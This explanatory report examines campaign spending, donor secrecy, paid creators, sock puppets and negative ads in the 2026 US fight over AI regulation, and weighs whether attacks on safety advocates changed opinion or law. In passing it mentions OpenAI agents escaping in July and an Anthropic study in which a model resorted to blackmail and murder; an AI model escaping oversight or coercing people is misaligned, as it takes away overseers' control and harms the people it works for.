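Anthropic is Public First Action's only publicly known donor, and its gifts can't be spent on elections. If the nonprofit has respected that restriction, donors it hasn't named supplied the whole $24.3 million. Leading the Future's super PACs are more open about their donors. Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors either, but in April Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI group of this kind sending money from undisclosed donors to super PACs.

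The New York Times reported that Dustin Moskovitz seemed to be involved when Public First Action was starting, but a representative told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropies were funding it. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep some donors anonymous "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

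Some donors may have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an engineer at an AI company who might not want their employer to know about a gift to its opponents. Safety groups made a similar case for privacy when OpenAI demanded Encode's full list of donors. But Encode was resisting a company's demand for its private records, while Public First Action was paying to influence elections. The Supreme Court also upheld disclosure rules for election spending in *Citizens United*, partly because voters can judge a message better if they know who paid for it.

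### The Colorado primary

In June 2026, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Colorado and $1 million attacking his opponent, Shannon Bird. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reported the transfer the day after Rutinel won. The fund did not have to disclose the transfer until later in July.

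The arrangement was legal. Public First confirmed the payment when asked and said Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements. The fund had endorsed Rutinel the previous October, in a district that is 40% Latino, so it had its own reasons to help him and was probably better than Public First at reaching Latino voters. But the House Democrats' main super PAC had discouraged AI groups from spending in the race, which gave Public First a reason to keep its role quiet. The evidence that Public First meant to hide its role is circumstantial, though it is documented that voters didn't know about it.

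The fund said in one ad that Bird "voted for police cooperation with ICE and raids on schools and hospitals". She had voted against a bill that would have stopped local authorities from cooperating with the immigration agency. One can fairly criticise that vote, but it was not a vote for raids on schools or hospitals.

Leading the Future did something similar to Bores, attacking him over Palantir's work for the same agency. In both races, donors who cared about AI paid for ads about immigration.

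### How negative were the ads?

The super PACs in the Public First network rarely attack candidates directly. White's tracker shows $838,300 spent against candidates, about 4% of the network's direct spending, compared with 22% for Leading the Future. Both shares are well below the 68% of all outside money spent against candidates in the 2026 congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, which used federal filings.

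Nearly all of the $838,300 was spent opposing one Florida Republican, Daniel Franzese. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Defending Our Values spent roughly equal sums opposing Franzese and supporting his rival, Scott Singer. A filing with the FEC (2026) splits an $8,780 bill for mailers in half between the two, which suggests that some of the opposition spending paid for a single leaflet comparing the candidates. The filing lists the printer and the price but not the leaflet's wording.

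Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic super PAC, reported no spending against anyone, though supporting a candidate also hurts that candidate's opponent. The Nation (2026) reported that the PAC spent more than $1.6 million in the final week of a North Carolina primary to help Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, a progressive who had promised to take on the AI lobby. This spending is awkward because the PAC's website promises to support "Democrats who put people before Big Tech".

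Most of the money was spent on Bores. According to the tracker, Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million supporting him. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million on Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending on attacks leaves about $13 million in support. Larger reported totals probably include other committees. One of these, DREAM NYC, had such close ties to the Bores campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about possible illegal coordination.

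Koltai found that the safety side's committees, like their opponents', ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Donald Trump depending on whose votes they wanted. Public First money paid for an ad supporting the Texas Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supporting the Texas Democrat Colin Allred, and neither mentioned AI.

The two sides sometimes support the same candidate. Leading the Future and Public First each spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the favourite in Florida's race for governor, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). Public First's ads cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026), yet preemption is Leading the Future's main goal. Both groups probably wanted the goodwill of the likely winner.

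Other pro-regulation groups have attacked more than Public First has. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported that Tomorrow Together was spending $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, about three times the total that Public First's own committees reported spending against candidates. According to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), two Democratic operatives set up the Guardrails Alliance in June with backing from union members and AI safety researchers, and in October it began a campaign against industry-backed candidates in both parties.

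### Paying creators to warn about AI

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) gives the best account of the creators paid by safety groups. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's SciShow, a popular science programme on YouTube. The episode drew 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

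The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. That would pay for 20 TikTok videos a month at the $5,000 per video that Build American AI's agency offered, though the institute funds projects and may get fewer, longer pieces. A separate programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

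The article gives no fee for any single creator and does not describe what viewers saw on screen, so it doesn't show whether the safety groups disclosed more than Build American AI did. ControlAI's chief executive did discuss the deals openly with the reporter. Taylor Lorenz's article on the industry's campaign (WIRED, 2026) warned that many influencers do not always reveal who pays them, which could apply to either side.

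Payment does not seem to have determined Green's opinion. He told the Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", which a sponsor would not have scripted. Build American AI, by contrast, gave its creators sample lines. But even independent creators can have a reason to choose frightening material. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said one of his flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The murder was a detail in Anthropic's own research paper, and there is no mention in the article of anyone paying for the video.

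### Conservative outreach and the watchdogs

Public First Action was more open about its approach to conservatives than Humans First, whose founders reportedly didn't mention their jobs at the Center for AI Safety. It announced its campaign under its own name, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The $15 million was to help a dozen Republican members of Congress who seemed supportive of AI safeguards. Conservative voters could therefore find out which group was behind the campaign, but not who had given it the money.

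The organisations that investigate the industry should answer the same questions. The Midas Project has a small income and refuses money from the companies it monitors, but neither fact identifies its current donors, and American charities generally don't have to publish donors' names. This report also does not establish who funds the Tech Oversight Project, whose press releases often attack Leading the Future's secrecy. The answer would matter to readers, especially if a rival of the companies it criticises were paying.

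The Midas Project also does opposition research. Tyler Johnston has traced people's former jobs, business partners and clients, much as Nirit Weiss-Blatt has traced safety donors. Johnston publishes the work under the group's name and usually shows the evidence, so the people named in it can respond. It is much harder to respond to anonymous accounts and invented reporters.

### The two sides compared

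In the table, "none known" means only that the reporting described so far on these groups contains no case, not that a thorough search found none.

| Method | AI industry and allies | Safety groups and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed donors | Documented: Build American AI | Documented: Public First Action |
| Paid creators | Documented: Build American AI, through an agency | Documented: ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute |
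| Negative advertisements | Documented: $8.2 million against Bores | Documented: $838,300 by Public First's super PACs; $1 million against Bird by a group it funded |
| Subpoenas | Documented: OpenAI's demands to at least seven nonprofits; intent to intimidate circumstantial | None known |
| Sock puppets | Documented: accounts run by a Build American AI vendor | None known |
| Fabricated reporters | Documented that a Leading the Future vendor used Acutus; circumstantial who ran "Michael Chen" | None known |

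The blank for subpoenas is little evidence of restraint, because a group needs a lawsuit before it can subpoena anyone. The blank for sock puppets is modest evidence that safety groups have used them less, or at least less clumsily. Anyone can open a fake account in five minutes, and safety groups have determined critics, such as Pirate Wires and Weiss-Blatt, who would gladly publish evidence of one. The evidence is only modest because many of the people looking for fake accounts have been looking at the industry. For example, Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) announced a tracker that covers only Leading the Future.

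Safety groups' documented failings are mostly omissions. They didn't say who gave the money or why an ad about immigration was running. Contractors on the industry's side went further and invented people, including a reporter and John Doomer, a supposed safety advocate with a rifle. This is a more basic deception than hiding an ad's funder, because voters still know they are seeing an ad, while someone who answers the fake reporter's questions or believes Doomer is real doesn't know that the person is invented.

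Leading the Future is more secretive about whom it hires. The watchdog complaint about its Delaware corporations alleges that two of them received more than 90% of the spending by two of its committees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations were formed on the same day and use mail centres as addresses. Public First's disclosures leave a bigger gap about its donors.

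### Does scale matter?

The spending gap is smaller than many safety advocates suggest. In April, Transformer raised the possibility that Public First was a "paper tiger". By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries and Public First Action $20 million, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Leading the Future has spent $37.6 million directly on federal candidates, about 1.6 times Public First's $23.3 million. These figures exclude the companies' own lobbying, which gives the industry a further advantage.

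How much a group can spend greatly affects its influence. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill will reasonably care which side can spend more in the next primary, and an $8 million attack is more frightening than an $838,000 one. But having less to spend is a poor excuse for secrecy. The voters in Colorado were choosing between two candidates in one district, where $2 million was a lot of money, and Leading the Future's ability to spend more elsewhere made no difference to them.

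## Have the campaigns changed opinion or law?

What both sides spent is easier to trace than what they achieved. No known document or testimony shows that an attack on an AI safety advocate changed a vote, the text of a bill or a president's mind, though such effects would be hard to see even if they were common.

A bill can fail for several reasons. Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, for instance, was nearly the opposite of its opponents' loudest complaint. Lobbying and efforts to discredit advocates also tend to come from the same organisations in the same weeks. A legislator who has heard both and votes no may have found the arguments persuasive, distrusted the bill's sponsors or feared losing the next election. Researchers also can't study the bills that legislators quietly decide not to write.

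Comparing the bills that companies attacked with the ones they ignored doesn't solve the problem. Companies rarely waste money on bills that have no chance, so the attacked bills may pass more often than the others even if every attack does some damage. (Hospital patients die more often than people who stay at home, but this doesn't show that hospitals kill them.)

Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's spending can decide whether a newly elected official supports a proposal. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, before the 2026 midterms. That total shows how much the donors cared about the outcome, but it doesn't show what their spending achieved.

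### Do attacks on a source work?

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides who sees an attack. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), the psychologists Ralph Barnes, Heather Johnston and colleagues compared attacks on a scientist's evidence with attacks on the scientist. They tested 439 American students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel.

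Each person read 24 scientific claims, half of which were there only to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other twelve, six stood alone and six came with an extra sentence that undermined them. One claim was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, readers then learned one of these things:

- The study had no control group.
- The scientist had faked data in it.
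- The scientist had faked data in an earlier paper.
- The scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years.
- The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards.
- Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy.

Readers rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The table shows how far each kind of attack moved the average rating against the claim. The figure in brackets is Cohen's *d*, which divides the shift by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

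| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the evidence | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Poor education | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Reputation for sloppiness | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Telling people about a scientist's financial interest did about as much damage as telling them that the study was flawed. It did slightly more among the adults, though the difference could be due to chance. The two attacks on competence had no detectable effect. If the same holds for AI, questioning METR's funding should work better than calling Eliezer Yudkowsky an author of fan fiction.

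There are good reasons not to apply the numbers directly to the fight over AI. Barnes and colleagues used invented or obscure claims so that nobody would already have an opinion about them, whereas many people have firm opinions about AI. The extra sentence stated the accusation as plain fact, and nobody answered it. Readers gave their ratings immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. A scientist who praises a product after taking money from its maker also has a more obvious conflict of interest than a safety group whose donor already shared its worries.

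In public disputes, the attacker often has a conflict of interest too. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* tested how such a conflict affects readers' trust in a scientist whose claim is disputed. Readers trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a conflict of interest than when the critic had none, with average ratings of 6.32 and 6.05 (*d* = 0.15). Only readers with greater scientific literacy showed this difference. The critic's expertise mattered more. Trust in the scientist averaged 6.54 when the critic's expertise was in an unrelated field and 5.83 when it was in a relevant one (*d* = 0.39). By this measure, pointing out that a venture capital firm has invested in AI would do little to restore trust in the person it attacked, while showing that the firm doesn't understand the subject might do more.

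Politicians' attacks seem to work mainly on people who already distrust experts. Egelhofer (2023), in *How Politicians’ Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions*, showed 548 Austrians the Twitter page of an invented politician who had shared two news stories about scientific studies. In one version, the politician added comments such as "it is hardly news that scientists lie". The comments reduced belief in the findings only among people with strong anti-elitist attitudes, who also found the politician more trustworthy and authentic. The study had fewer participants than planned, and Egelhofer advises caution about results for subgroups. It is still the closest match to President Trump's post calling fears of AI a "hoax", and it suggests that the post mostly influenced people who were already inclined to agree.

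A partisan label can also reduce trust in a source. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that when Trump supporters learned that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden, they trusted the journal much less and American scientists in general a little less. People who call AI safety "woke" may be hoping for a similar reaction. But *Nature* had endorsed a candidate, while the safety groups' largest political network supports candidates in both parties.

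Advocates could also damage their own credibility by campaigning, though the evidence is mixed. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes a large experiment in which scientists who joined protests against oil and gas drilling seemed no less credible than scientists who only endorsed the protests. The experiment didn't include scientists who stayed out of the dispute, so it can't show whether taking sides at all harms credibility.

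There is less research on AI experts. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of American adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists. People who rate AI scientists poorly because of unintended consequences may agree with safety advocates, so the result doesn't show that the public distrusts people who warn about AI.

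No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of attacks on an AI safety advocate. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by showing people one of METR's findings, followed by a criticism of the test, a sentence about METR's donors, or nothing. Some readers would also see METR's reply, and all of them would answer questions afterward and again a week later.

### Public opinion in autumn 2026

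By October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support had risen by six points since December 2025 and included 61% of Republicans. Other polls from the same weeks point in the same direction:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults held that view in late September, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.
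- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.
- MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in early October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.
- Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found on 2 November that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

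If the industry's campaigns were meant to make the public less willing to regulate AI, they had failed by the time of the election. There is no sign of a decline in support for regulation that they could have caused, though no poll can rule out that support would have grown even faster without them.

The polls give much less evidence about the effect of attacks on advocates. Pollsters asked about AI, rules and companies, but not whether people trusted METR, Encode or effective altruists. Someone who read the attacks in September could have come to distrust all three and still want strict laws. The closest evidence comes from Navigator Research, which asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, and AI companies got 21%. This suggests that people still trusted outside evaluators in general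 after the attacks on METR. But the question didn't name any organisation, and most respondents had probably never heard of METR.

The biggest change was in how much people cared about AI. In December 2025, 7% put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53% in the Quinnipiac University Poll, had barely changed since March. The events of that autumn seem to have made existing worries more urgent without making many more people worried. The backlash against Jacob Coxon may even have added to this urgency, because people who attacked his warning also spread it, but the polls can't separate the effects of the warning and the backlash.

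One of these results complicates a defence of the advocates. In November 2025 Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI were not the ones that worried the billionaires. Ten months later, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, though, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The 73% figure doesn't prove David Sacks right about "propaganda money", because the poll followed the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and Coxon's resignation, which would both have been news whoever funded the safety groups.

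### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

OpenAI served its subpoena on Encode while the legislature was still debating SB 53. If the company meant the subpoena to stop the bill, it failed. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 is a much milder law than SB 1047 would have been. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model or require outside audits. An obvious reason is the defeat of SB 1047, since Senator Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom had also appointed a panel of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, that recommended transparency. The false claims about SB 1047 may have contributed by making stricter rules look unreasonable. There is no testimony that the attacks on Dan Hendrycks or on effective altruism influenced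 SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act is better evidence that the industry got something it wanted. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* records that the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed what City & State (2025) called "a complete rewrite". Legislators at first rejected it, and their leaders later won back some of what she had removed. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year.

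The agreed changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeated violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the amending bill, introduced in January 2026, would largely match California's law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), developers would still have to write safety plans, alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, and pay a fee to register with a new state office.

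There are at least four possible reasons for Hochul's rewrite:

1. **Lobbying.** New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from one of the sponsors, says that technology firms spent millions lobbying against the bill.
2. **California's example.** SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made text that companies already had to follow. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced "patchwork policy".
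3. **Pressure from Washington.** Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that eight days before the signing, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
4. **The threat to Alex Bores.** In November, Leading the Future had announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor.

The timing of the announcement about Bores fits the idea that Hochul took it as a warning, especially as she faced an election herself in 2026, but it fits the other explanations equally well. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes the network's published objection that the bill exemplified "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". That is an argument about policy, whether or not it is fair. Legislative leaders then pushed for a stronger law than the governor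 had offered, which suggests the announcement had not frightened them.

The lobbying against the RAISE Act and the weakening of the bill are both documented. The evidence that the lobbying weakened the bill is circumstantial but fairly strong, because the final text moved towards what the companies wanted. The only evidence that the attack on Bores played a part is its timing.

### Preemption

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators who had supported the moratorium, including its main promoter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear that they would lose. Even so, the vote was a heavy defeat for the companies that wanted to block state regulation.

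Leading the Future launched the next month, and Sacks made his remarks about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November, so neither could have influenced the vote. If the later campaigns against advocates had worked, Congress should have become more willing to override state laws than it was at the time of the vote.

There is little sign that the campaigns have changed opinion or law. Leading the Future and Build American AI spent $10 million promoting preemption in 2025, but Congress didn't pass it that year, and Trump issued his executive order instead. A president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, but can't cancel the state's laws by executive order alone. In November 2026, *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) still described a single federal law preempting the states as something the industry's side wanted.

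The executive order is the policy most closely connected with an attack on advocates, because Sacks was advising the White House on AI when he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" in October 2025. The president issued the order against state regulation that December. But Sacks had long opposed such rules, so it is more likely that he attacked the advocates because he wanted preemption than that his attack persuaded the White House to want it.

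### The White House between September and December 2026

Johnston wrote on 25 September 2026 that the backlash was "in many ways" working and had "gained sway" with politicians and the White House. The evidence was the Pentagon slogan against effective altruism, which the White House had reposted, and Trump's "hoax" post. This shows that the administration was using the critics' language, but not that the critics changed any decision.

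Federal policy then moved the other way. On 29 September, four days after Johnston's article, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind.) In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A month after a Pentagon account posted the slogan against effective altruism, the task force also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents.

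In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

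Safety advocates had been asking for outside checks and incident reporting for years, though they wanted these required by law so that companies couldn't abandon them. The attacks on METR evidently didn't make outside checks unacceptable to the White House. The attacks might have helped keep the commitments voluntary, but Trump had opposed binding AI rules long before September and had cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

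No published account explains what softened Trump's tone. The polls may have mattered, since Labow reports that only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI in late September. The incidents involving OpenAI's agents, pressure from security officials or the companies' own requests for coordination may also have mattered.

The choice of auditors could provide better evidence of whether the attacks on METR have had an effect. If a company or an official rejected METR as an auditor and cited its links to effective altruism, that would be a documented case of discrediting changing a decision. A rejection on the grounds that METR has only about 35 employees would instead show that an ordinary argument had succeeded.

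### Has anyone gone quiet?

A chilling effect occurs when people stop doing something lawful because they fear the consequences. The best-known examples in this dispute only partly fit this definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode kept quiet about OpenAI's full demands for a while, but only to avoid distracting from SB 53. The Midas Project had trouble getting insurance but kept publishing. No safety group, researcher or legislator is publicly known to have abandoned AI policy because of an attack.

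Public statements are poor evidence of whether the campaigns have deterred legislators or researchers. A politician who admitted dropping a bill out of fear of attack ads would look weak, and a researcher who avoided a topic might describe the decision, even privately, as a change of interests. Counting bills wouldn't help much either. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. If the campaign against Bores deterred ten legislators from introducing one bill each the next year, the total would fall by about 1%, which would be easy to miss.

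Confidential interviews, like those Matthes and colleagues held with tobacco researchers, would work better. Interviewers could ask state legislators and their staff about bills they had considered and dropped. Researchers could also compare legislators who planned to run for Congress, where Leading the Future spends most of its money, with those who didn't. If the threat worked, those who planned to run should have become less willing to sponsor AI safety bills.

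Illinois adopted SB 315 after Leading the Future had made Bores its main target, which is evidence against a general retreat by state legislators. The campaigns could still have deterred individual legislators, particularly those with no national reputation and no safety group ready to spend millions on their behalf.

### Did the attacks help their targets?

The clearest documented withdrawal was on the industry's side, when Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money. He wrote that the network reflected badly on the company, but he didn't single out the fake accounts or the campaign against Bores, so it isn't clear which part of its conduct mattered most. No one has produced a similar written explanation from a legislator on the other side.

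Other donors also stopped giving, at least for a while. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. The network may have had enough money, since it still had plenty left after the election. In the same week of October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the growth of the opposing committees.

Gage counts $44.4 million in election spending by super PACs that favour tighter AI rules and $27.9 million by the industry's side. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Molly White's tracker, which shows Leading the Future alone spending $37.6 million, but even with White's figure, the industry's critics spent more. The evidence that the industry's attacks brought in money for its critics is circumstantial. Some donors probably gave because of the industry's tactics. The OpenAI employees who supported the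 Guardrails Alliance, for example, did so during the row over Brockman's gifts. Others may have been responding to Coxon's warning or to AI itself, and Anthropic's staff had become rich enough to give a great deal.

Opponents have used the tricks in their own campaigns. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* says it has brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to refuse Leading the Future's support. Its reasons include Acutus, the paid TikTok videos and the John Doomer account, which it calls "Jonathan Doomer". It also exaggerates by saying that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, although the documented donors are people connected with those companies, and by repeating the overstated claim that the Doomer account called for violence.

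It is harder to show that being attacked wins votes. Bores became much better known but lost by a few points. In November, all eleven candidates whom Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, according to Gage, but many of them were Republicans, and Democrats did well everywhere that night. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry, but those voters were deciding what to allow near their homes, and most had probably never heard of the subpoenas or the sock puppets.
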